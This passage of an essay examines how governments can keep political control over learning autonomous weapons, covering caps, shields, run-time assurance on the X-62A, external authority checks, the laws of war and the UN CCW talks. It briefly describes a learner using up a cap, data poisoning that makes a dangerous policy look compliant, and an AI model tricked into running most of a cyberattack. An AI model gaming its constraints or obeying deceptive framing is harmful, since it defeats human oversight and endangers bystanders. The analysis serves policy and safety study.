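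Caps and weights can lead to different choices when the war changes. If the enemy sent ten times as many drones while the number of innocent aircraft stayed the same, the three policies would yield 60, 80 and 90 intercepts a day, with the same wrongful engagements as before. C would then score better than B at any weight below 40, so a battery with a weight of 20 would switch from B to C, whereas one with a cap of 0.10 would stay with B. The weight works somewhat like the legal rule of proportionality, under which attackers weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the cap works more like a prohibition. A government has to decide whether a heavier attack should justify more risk to bystanders.

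A learner may also use up all that a cap allows. Many algorithms enforce a cap with an adjustable weight on the capped quantity, which they raise while the quantity is above the cap and lower while it is below. With a cap of 0.10, the weight would stay around 4, where B and C score the same, and the battery would follow C on about one day in five. It would average 8.2 intercepts and 0.10 wrongful engagements, exactly meeting the cap. The cap therefore would not rule out C, as a minister might assume it did. Engineers can prevent this by applying the cap to each day's policy instead of the long-run average.

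A more serious drawback of the moving weight is that it rises only after errors have occurred. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a battery that learns in operation would make those errors with real missiles. The cap also depends on a correct estimate of *K*(π), and an enemy who corrupts the data the battery learns from may make a dangerous policy appear to comply.

### Bounds and shields

Engineers therefore add limits that hold regardless of what the system learns. The simplest are bounds on area, time and type of target. Pentagon policy already relies on them. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must end an engagement or seek more input from its operator if it cannot complete the engagement within its limits of time, place and conditions, as the independent researcher Burak Oktenli points out in an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

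A few lines of ordinary code could compare each of the battery's proposed shots with a box on the map, a list of permitted hours and a list of permitted targets. The code does not learn, and testers can check every branch of it. It guarantees that the battery will not fire outside the box or the hours, provided that its clock and position are right and the map is up to date. An enemy can make the clock and position wrong by sending false satellite-navigation signals. The limit on target type is the weakest of the three because it usually relies on the learned model to identify the target, so the battery can still fire at the wrong thing within the box and the permitted hours.

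A shield is a more capable filter. Before the learner acts, the shield works out which actions could lead to a forbidden result and blocks them. Looking ahead is essential because an action may do no harm itself but leave the system with no safe options a moment later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, introduced the term to reinforcement learning and described two places to put a shield. It can go before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, checking its choice and replacing it when necessary.

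*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of run-time checks on robots, illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot's planner may be a black box, but a separate program can still calculate how much room it needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + safety margin

A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 1 metre during a half-second reaction time and another metre while braking at 2 metres per second squared. With a half-metre margin, it needs 2.5 metres of clear space. If its sensors put the nearest obstacle 3 metres away but could be wrong by 0.8 metres, it can count on only 2.2 metres, so the program should slow or stop it regardless of the planner's confidence level.

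A shield for the battery could similarly keep wreckage off houses. A drone that loses power at 1,000 metres while flying at 50 metres a second falls for about 14 seconds and travels some 700 metres, ignoring air resistance. The shield would block any shot that put a house within reach of the debris. If the physics and the map are right, this protects the houses from the first day, while the battery is still learning.

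But the suburb surrounds the power station, so the shield would forbid nearly every late shot. The battery would have to fire early and waste missiles on decoys, or let some drones through. Once a drone was over the houses, the battery might be permitted only to hold fire. Whoever writes the shield has therefore decided to accept wasted missiles and more risk to the power station. The ministry should make that decision, just as it should set the penalty weight.

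### Run-time assurance and the X-62A

An aircraft has to keep flying, so a safety system that blocks a dangerous action must also supply a safe one. Run-time assurance does this by pairing a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers understand well. A monitor switches control to the backup when the main controller is about to break a limit. The F-16 fighter has long had such a system to keep unconscious or disoriented pilots from hitting the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

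Singletary and colleagues built a gentler version that takes over gradually. It keeps simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present position, and finds the smallest margin *h* by which that turn would stay within all the limits. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − *m*) × pilot's command + *m* × backup command, where *m* = e^(−β*h*)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. Well inside the limits, *m* is close to zero and the pilot notices nothing. As the margin shrinks to zero, *m* rises to one and the backup takes full control. The mathematics guarantees that an aircraft that starts where the backup can save it will stay within that region, whether a human or an AI gives the other commands.

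That guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues model as a single point flying without wind. They tested the system on a real aircraft in September 2024, in 14 trials over five flights. A test pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system held both limits. When the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, the measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the controls took time to respond. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 trials as successes. The overshoot was harmless, but a government that needs to keep a system from ever reaching the point where harm begins should set the limit some way short of it.

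A human flew in all of those trials. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly. The filter kept the network within its limits after some tuning, but only in simulation.

Flights of the same aircraft, the X-62A, give better evidence about learned software. It is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California has modified to imitate other aircraft. From December 2022, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew it with AI agents that had learned dogfighting (close-range combat between fighters). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents learned by trial and error in "billions" of simulated runs under varied conditions and rules of engagement,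 not from records of human pilots' fights.

The school kept an older protective system around this new software. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

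In the first half of December 2022, AI agents from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory made 12 flights against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) notes that the agents behaved somewhat differently than they had in the simulator. By September 2023, DARPA's programme had made 21 flights, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of them. Engineers often made the changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air, the commandant of the Test Pilot School told Aerospace America. The laboratory's team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. One of the laboratory's officials credited the safety trips with making this possible in Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial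 intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. People made and loaded each new version, so this was very fast retraining between missions, not learning in operation.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles an hour. The results are classified. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The commandant of the USAF Test Pilot School said that the agents broke none of the training rules during the campaign, The Debrief reported.

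These flights strongly support one claim made by those who would command machines like subordinates, which is that limits outside a learned controller can stay fixed while the controller changes. Engineers then need not prove that each new version is safe before it flies. But the safety trips only protect an aircraft from dangerous flying, not from attacking the wrong target. The team handled rules about where an agent could fire, and whether its line of fire was clear, by training and testing the agents. It did this because nobody yet had formal methods for verifying such software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). A political limit on the use of force would be much more like these combat rules than like a limit on roll rate.

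The tests were also simpler than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the X-62A had not used real sensors or faced jamming or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, however, an AI agent used live data from a real infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*. A parallel project tested improved safety rules meant to keep agents within limits set by the user, which is closer to what a commander would need. In 2025, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that learned to dodge missiles in simplified simulations, and then flew them on the X-62A, according to Aerospace America. The school plans to add a radar and network links next.

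Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that the dogfights contributed to his decision to go ahead with drones that fight alongside crewed jets. The company Shield AI says its software flew several of these drones in formation on 26 October 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The drones have no safety pilot on board to take over after a trip.

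Run-time assurance also needs a safe backup, which weapons often lack. An aircraft's backup can be to return to level flight. The battery's obvious backup is to hold fire, which protects anyone flying overhead but exposes the power station to attack.

### An authority check outside the model

Burak Oktenli would accept that risk for the gravest actions. In his June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, he proposes a separate mechanism that determines whether a weapon may act, with inaction as the default. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a fixed time for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. A drone could reposition or gather more sensor data without approval, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

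He puts the check outside the AI model, preferably in hardware that the model cannot alter, because an enemy may be able to persuade the model to abandon its own restraint. His example is a cyberattack on roughly thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025. The attackers persuaded an AI model that it was conducting an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of the attack.

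*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a paper on run-time checks for AI agents, treats each mandatory condition as a gate. The system may act only if every gate that applies is open, and a gate whose status is unknown counts as closed. For these conditions, the paper rejects the alternative of adding up weighted measures of risk and allowing the action if the total is low enough.

Suppose the battery's cameras show a drone inside the permitted area, but jamming has knocked out the receiver that picks up civilian identification signals. A weighted score might let the good camera image make up for the missing signal. With gates, the battery holds fire until either the receiver recovers or a qualified person resolves the question and the system records who did so and why. Choosing between scores and gates resembles choosing between a penalty weight and a cap, but it applies to a single shot instead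 of a day's average.

The check guarantees that the weapon will take no listed action without valid permission, even if the model is mistaken or deceived. This guarantee is of little use unless the list includes every action that matters and the enemy cannot deceive the check with the same false evidence that deceived the model. Oktenli also recognises that many harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. His main remedy is to require more authority as the stakes rise, which will not help much if no single step looks serious. The battery's change of firing distance was an example of this, since each shot was a legitimate one at a drone.

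In August, Oktenli addressed how a weapon should regain a permission it has lost. Suppose jamming cuts a drone's data link and degrades its sensors, so it rightly loses permission to attack. Then the link returns for a few seconds. If full permission returns at once, the enemy can pulse the jammer to influence when the drone may fire. Oktenli's rule is to remove permission immediately and restore it slowly, after good evidence has lasted for some time, a second source has confirmed it, or an operator has intervened.

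One objection is that an enemy could then jam constantly to create a safe haven. Oktenli replies that giving the drone full authority on bad evidence would not defeat the jamming either, and that the drone should keep whatever permissions its remaining evidence supports, such as tracking a target or flying home. He accepts that a short-range defence under mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a drone searching for targets near civilians. This is a large concession for the battery, since it may have under a minute to fire.

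One of his conditions fits poorly with learning in operation. He wants each permission tied to the evidence behind it, including the version of the model, so changing the version cancels the permission. If the battery updated itself every hour, it would need fresh authorisation every hour. A force that could not accept this would have to freeze the model during combat or drop the condition and let the permission cover software that nobody had examined.

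### Encoding law and command intent

An authority check still needs rules to apply. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to program the laws of war into a weapon, with US Army funding, in the late 2000s. He named it the "ethical governor" after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The weapon's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor tests it against prohibitions and obligations people have drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It allows the attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation calls for it. It then searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination that keeps expected civilian harm acceptably low, and blocks the attack if it finds none. In one simulated test, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and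 the governor blocked an attack on them.

Arkin also designed a component that changes in use. After each strike, it compares the actual harm to civilians with the harm the system predicted. If the actual harm is greater, the component raises a number that Arkin called guilt. As this number passes set thresholds, the weapon loses access to more of its munitions. The number cannot fall during a mission, so experience during the mission can only make the weapon more restrained. The design is an early version of both William Boothby's rule that a weapon must not learn to exceed its limits and Oktenli's slow recovery.

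Arkin's design makes the legal reasoning explicit, so a lawyer could read it and a minister could have it changed. But like the limit on target type, the design depends on recognition, since the governor can apply a rule about cemeteries only if other software recognises one.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, whose Breaking Defense essay proposed building commanders' intent into software, would rely more on degrees of authority. Their scheme combines constraints with a weighting function that strengthens or weakens different kinds of behaviour according to mission priorities, risk and circumstances. They are extending it with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that authority shifts gradually between human and machine, moving from supervision towards autonomous response as conditions change faster.

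Oktenli's weapon, by contrast, loses permissions when its information about the battlefield becomes unreliable, often when events are moving fastest. Annett and Giordano's approach would keep a force fighting when headquarters cannot keep up. Oktenli's would be easier for political leaders to rely on, because they could know in advance what the force will not do. The *Breaking Defense* scheme might offer the same assurance if some policy limits had weights that no circumstance could reduce, but those limits would then work as gates.

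The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt focuses on the commander rather than the software. In a book chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, she proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would make decisions in advance with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down simulations of very fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that people could work through each decision. They would speed up simulations of systems that do almost nothing for weeks, such as underwater patrols.

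The directive would set out what the system can do, the conditions and missions for which it is authorised, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, the legal framework, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep. Some clauses would be political. Devitt asks, for example, whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret patrol should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens if doing so would reveal its position. Few naval officers would want to make that decision alone, and with a directive, someone would at least have to ask the government before the vessel sailed.

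Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have a poor record of improving the outcomes that matter to patients, because decisions near the end of life change quickly and people struggle to imagine them in enough detail. War is hardly more predictable, but she replies that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine "will not be capable of changing its mind" about the agreement or departing from its authorised actions.

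That holds for a frozen model inside firm limits. For a system that learns in operation, the directive would also have to specify which changes in behaviour require a new signature. It would be sensible to include a shift in where the wreckage falls.

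## The view that people must judge each attack

Under Kate Devitt's directives, commanders would make the important decisions before a machine leaves base. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many governments think that decisions made so early cannot settle whether a particular attack is acceptable. They hold that law and morality require a person's judgement about each specific target at a specific place and time, and that objectives and limits set in advance can help with that judgement but cannot replace it.

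The usual name for this demand is meaningful human control. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) recounts that Article 36, the British campaign group where he was managing partner, coined the fuller phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Without the words "individual attacks", an army could describe a month of fighting as one attack and have a commander approve it once. Article 36 asks for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, a chance for someone to intervene in time, and a person who is accountable for the result.

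### Why general orders are not enough

The legal argument rests on three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

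A programmer can hardly do this weighing months ahead. The advantage of destroying a bridge depends on whether enemy tanks are about to cross it, and the harm depends on who is on it. In the first days, the commander who left the air-defence battery switched on could expect wreckage from its interceptions to fall on fields. By the end of the week, leaving it on meant that wreckage would fall on a suburb, and nobody had judged whether that was acceptable. On this view, the lack of that judgement is a failure in itself, regardless of how many drones the battery stopped.

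Most people who hold this view do not insist that a person fire every shot. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of talks in Geneva that September, the ICRC explains that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. Singapore objected to draft wording that would require people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds. Norway replied that the wording did not mean constant control, only that people must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law requires one.

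Norway also wanted to limit how many engagements a weapon may carry out before someone must reauthorise it. With a limit of 20 engagements, an officer would probably have reviewed the battery several times during the week of decoys. These reviews would have helped only if the officer's screen had shown where the wreckage was landing.

Human Rights Watch has long also argued on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to end a life, because it cannot understand what a life is worth. Critics answer that an artillery shell understands nothing either, and that frightened soldiers often deliberate very little. But a gunner chose where the shell would land and knew something about the place, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill someone nobody had considered. The moral argument is strongest against weapons that target people. It applies less directly to a battery that shoots at drones, although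 in that case too, nobody had considered the residents of the suburb.

This view is mainly about protecting people from unlawful attacks, and it is less closely connected with political control than it may seem. A colonel could judge every attack carefully while fighting a campaign that his government wants to end. Still, the view offers political leaders a person at each attack who may know why the country is fighting, and who can stop when the attack no longer serves that purpose. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) comes closer to political control by including a responsible chain of command and an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters.

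### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave an account of what would make control meaningful. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, a person controls an action when the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful control.

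The first condition, tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to imagine that a reason had been different and ask, for example, whether the attack would have stopped if a school bus had driven into the target area.

The battery passes part of this test. The ministry wanted to save missiles for real weapons, and the battery did so once it had learned to recognise decoys, so learning improved its tracking of that reason. But it never responded to the safety of the residents, and it would have fired at the same distance if the suburb had been empty. This was already true on the first day, when the wreckage fell on the fields only because early shots happened to score best. The ministry's tests had missed this problem, and learning exposed it.

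A learning system can also begin to respond to something that only correlates with the reason people care about. Suppose real weapons mostly arrive at night and decoys by day. The battery might learn to fire in the dark and wait in daylight, which would work well until the enemy sent real weapons by day. Testers can check which reasons a system responds to, but they cannot be sure that it will respond to the same ones after it has learned more.

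The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. At the power station, the engineers understood the learning procedure but did not know about the suburb. The crew knew about the suburb but not that the firing distance could change. The ministry knew the test results, which were out of date within a week. Together they had most of the necessary knowledge, but no one person knew enough to meet the condition.

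Learning in operation will keep reopening this gap, because what people know about the system will be based on an earlier version. A government could close it by giving one officer responsibility for reviewing each important change, the training to understand it and the power to reverse it, but that officer would have to review changes as fast as the system learns.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that fires by itself could in principle meet both. An officer who presses a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target, would meet neither. The theory therefore explains why a human in the loop may not be enough, but it only partly supports Article 36's demand. Someone who accepted the theory could instead side with the engineers who want to build limits into the machine.

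### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wanted other autonomous weapons to be subject to limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use near civilians. It also wanted a person to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off.

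In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

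The ICRC supports a ban on using weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also wants the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The working paper does not mention learning during use, but these requirements might allow a jammer that learns within a narrow range of signals and rule out a frozen model that behaves erratically.

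The ICRC has indirectly taken a position on self-modification. It insisted on keeping four measures for human control in the UN draft of July 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's description of the draft, one of these measures was the assurance that only a human can change target and mission parameters.

The battery would be a hard case for the ICRC's test. To anticipate its effects, a commander would have had to know on the first day how its firing distance might change and where the wreckage would then fall. If the ministry could show that no possible change would put wreckage on houses, the battery could pass. Otherwise, its learning would be a reason to keep it out of service.

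### Fielding only frozen models

A simpler rule would be to deploy only frozen models. A force would train, test and review a model, then lock it until people approved a replacement. Inspectors could easily check compliance by comparing the model's fingerprints from before and after a mission. A short program can compute this fingerprint from the model's parameters, and it will almost certainly change if any parameter does. The test results would still apply to the model in service, and someone would have signed off on each new version.

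Some governments and their advisers have proposed narrower rules than this for weapons that change themselves. In 2018 China proposed to define lethal autonomous weapons partly by "evolution", meaning that they can learn from the environment and expand their functions beyond what humans expect. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce weapons able to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework. A battery that only adjusts its firing distance might not fit either description.

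The main objection to freezing is that the enemy will keep adapting. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can give confident but wrong results in another, and that operators cannot consistently spot these errors at the time. A frozen battery would have spared the suburb but might have had no missiles left for a real attack. Faster retraining would reduce this risk. The team behind the X-62A fighter tests often changed the aircraft's software overnight, but a legal review at that speed could easily become a formality.

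A rule about parameters would also not cover an AI agent that changes its behaviour by writing notes to itself. To cover such an agent, a force would have to lock its memory too, or have someone approve each note before it took effect.

A compromise is to run a learning copy beside the frozen model. The copy receives the same data but fires nothing, and the system records each case in which the copy would have acted differently. After a few days an officer could have seen that the copy would wait until the target was two kilometres away, checked where the wreckage would fall, and decided whether to adopt the change. Engineers already test driving software this way. The method would suit a battery better than a jammer, whose signal can be tested only by transmitting it.

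Freezing a model does not correct a bad choice that people made before launch. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia appears to have carried a frozen model trained to recognise propane tanks. A rule against learning would not have ruled out that target, but the ICRC's limit to objects that are military by nature would have done so.

### The American alternative

The United States rejects the term "human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In March 2026 American diplomats proposed the wording "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The diplomats argue that existing law already demands human judgement where it matters, that people remain responsible in any case, and that a fixed standard would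 handicap forces whose enemies don't follow it. They also think the right amount of judgement varies. A counter-drone defence under heavy attack may need less live human input than an armed drone searching for targets in a city.

This position stems from the complaint that there is no way to measure whether human control is "meaningful". Two lawyers could disagree about whether a person controls a given weapon, and neither could prove the other wrong. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* largely concedes the point about the word. It uses "meaningful" as a placeholder for the idea that some human control is necessary, and says that "sufficient" or "adequate" would also do until states work out the details.

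The complaint applies equally to "appropriate". The law of war also relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", whose meaning officers and courts work out case by case. States can set numerical limits on some parts of control, such as how many hours a weapon may operate, over what area, and how many times it may fire before someone reauthorises it. But such limits do little to show whether the person reauthorising the weapon is thinking. The Lieber Institute mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system had proposed. An American standard of "appropriate" judgement would also have to rule out such brief reviews.

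Pakistan's delegate argued in the United Nations debate that care and capacity differ in substance, because care is a standard of conduct and capacity is an ability to act. Under a duty of care alone, a commander who took every reasonable step has complied, even if the weapon then behaves in a way the commander could not have limited. With a weapon that learns, this could happen often and through nobody's fault. A government that wants to keep authority over the weapon needs people who can change or stop it, because diligence without that power is not enough.

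Britain has taken a middle position. Its delegation accepted the American point that the law does not expressly require human control, but argued that forces cannot comply with the law without human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

### The UN negotiations

States have discussed the question since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or limits particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

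Its draft covered weapons that choose their own targets within a category. Norway's delegate gave an example at an earlier session that week, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The definition does not apply if an operator sends a weapon against a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road, but it does if the operator tells the weapon to find enemy vehicles. The definition would cover the battery, since it picks its own targets from whatever drones arrive.

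The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December, contained the clearest wording on learning. States were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The word "significantly" would have left each state to decide how much a weapon may change those parameters by itself.

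By the final session the clause forbade such changes unless a human carried out or authorised them. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate objected and wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that a system might lawfully update itself within preset limits with no human involved at the time. This resembles William Boothby's rule that a weapon may learn but may not learn to exceed its bounds. On 3 September the chair circulated a revision using the word "material", on the ground that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

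A clause on mission parameters seems to have remained until the last hours. A United Nations transcript shows that on the final day Türkiye told the group it understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised.

Even the December wording might not have covered the battery's change in firing distance. The battery's area, hours and type of target stayed the same all week, and a lawyer could argue that firing distance is a tactic, not a mission parameter. A separate provision in the GGE on LAWS draft fits the case better. It called for a new legal review of any modification with a significant impact on a weapon's anticipated effects, and a change that made wreckage fall on houses instead of fields would surely qualify. The draft left open whether a change the weapon made to itself counted as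 a modification.

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But it says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The changes removed references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

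For learning weapons, the loss of predictability may matter more than the wording on mission parameters. The ICRC had relied on predictability, together with the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate, to deal with systems that behave differently than they did in tests. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

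By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW. Those 70 were a majority of the parties but far from a consensus. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations at the Review Conference in November would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

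The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, pointing to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. A weapon that learns in operation would most likely fall into that category.

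## The view that delegation itself weakens political control

A ban on unpredictable weapons would still let armies field learning systems whose effects commanders could anticipate well enough to obey the law. Some theorists of war think such a system could weaken its government's authority even if it operated within the law and every limit the government had set. They worry that when leaders let a machine that finds its own methods make the choices left open by those limits, the leaders give up some control over what kind of war they are fighting.

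### The argument step by step

Several writers supply parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Policy governs a war only so far as political leaders can reshape how their forces fight while the war unfolds.
2. A system that learns in operation finds means that those leaders never considered.
3. The means a force uses have political effects. They may widen the war, cost the government its legitimacy or rule out a settlement.
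4. So when leaders delegate to such a system, some politically important choices happen without anyone in authority making them, and policy governs less of the war.

The premise about reshaping a war is a conceptual claim about what it means for policy to govern. On 8 January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans, two weeks after negotiators in Ghent had signed a peace treaty and before the news had crossed the Atlantic. Both governments had sent those troops, but neither could adapt the battle to its new policy. Those who compare learning machines to distant fleets could accept this but reply that governments have always tolerated such gaps in control. The premise is compatible with that reply, because it treats control as a matter of degree.

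Judging whether a learning system will find means that leaders never considered requires evidence about that particular system. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, played moves that surprised experts. The political theorist Elke Schwarz recounts in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that one of its programmers said the moves were "out of our hands". A jammer that can transmit only in a narrow band has far fewer options. It might find a signal that no engineer had thought of without doing anything that a minister would want to know about.

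Few people deny that military means can have political effects, but how often they do is a question of evidence. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The navy regarded this as a signalling procedure, but nobody in Washington knew that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Kenneth Payne (2018) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence* that shoals of underwater robots at bottlenecks in the ocean might one day detect submarines by tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. Admirals would see the robots as a tactical tool, but the robots could expose the submarines that a nuclear state relies on to retaliate.

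The conclusion that delegation itself weakens political control does not quite follow from the premises. Leaders who never considered a method may still hear of it soon after the system adopts it, and then accept or forbid it. The argument must also assume that leaders find out too late, or from information they cannot judge. Engineers have some influence over this, since they can make a system report large changes in its own behaviour.

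The argument does not require machines to make decisions in any deep sense. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that critics of autonomous weapons misuse the word "decision". *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that machines deserve scrutiny because they change the role of human decision-makers, even if they do not decide as people do. In the battery's case, it is enough for the argument that a risk moved from people in the open fields to the residents without any person choosing this.

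### What is left for policy once fighting starts

Ares Compagnoni (2023) puts this view most bluntly in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*. He imagines a machine far more intelligent than people but without consciousness, and so without purposes of its own. A state that expects a relentless attack by such a machine has to prepare an equally relentless defence, and both sides may escalate without anyone wanting it. Compagnoni grants that people can program the machine to stay within policy limits, but he thinks this still leaves "a diminished policy role after the conflict started".

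He makes the point in a single sentence, but his essay suggests a reason for it. Human orders would slow the machine down, so leaders would put their own side at a disadvantage each time they paused to reconsider. The machine's limits would reflect what the government wanted when engineers programmed them, and changing them during a battle would bring the same disadvantage.

A war game that Payne described in a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council supports this a little. People at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, played out a crisis that set China against the United States and its allies, and were told to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. As Payne remembered it, the players escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other had left more to its machines. No computers took part, so the game is evidence of how people may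 react to an enemy's delegation, but not of how machines would behave.

Compagnoni's claim is weaker if ministers can change the limits during the war. A ban on striking across a border is still a policy decision in the third week of fighting if somebody could lift it and has chosen not to. He was also writing about a hypothetical machine, and conceded that the AI of early 2023 would probably not change the nature of war. But the pressure he describes comes mainly from speed and from an equally fast enemy, so machines well short of superintelligence could produce it.

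Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, gives a more fundamental reason why leaders need to keep reshaping a war. People often discover what they want, and how badly they want it, only after the fighting starts. An insult to national prestige may make a government fight for an island it had been ready to trade away, and heavy losses may have the opposite effect. Because these preferences form during the war, no one can program them into a machine beforehand.

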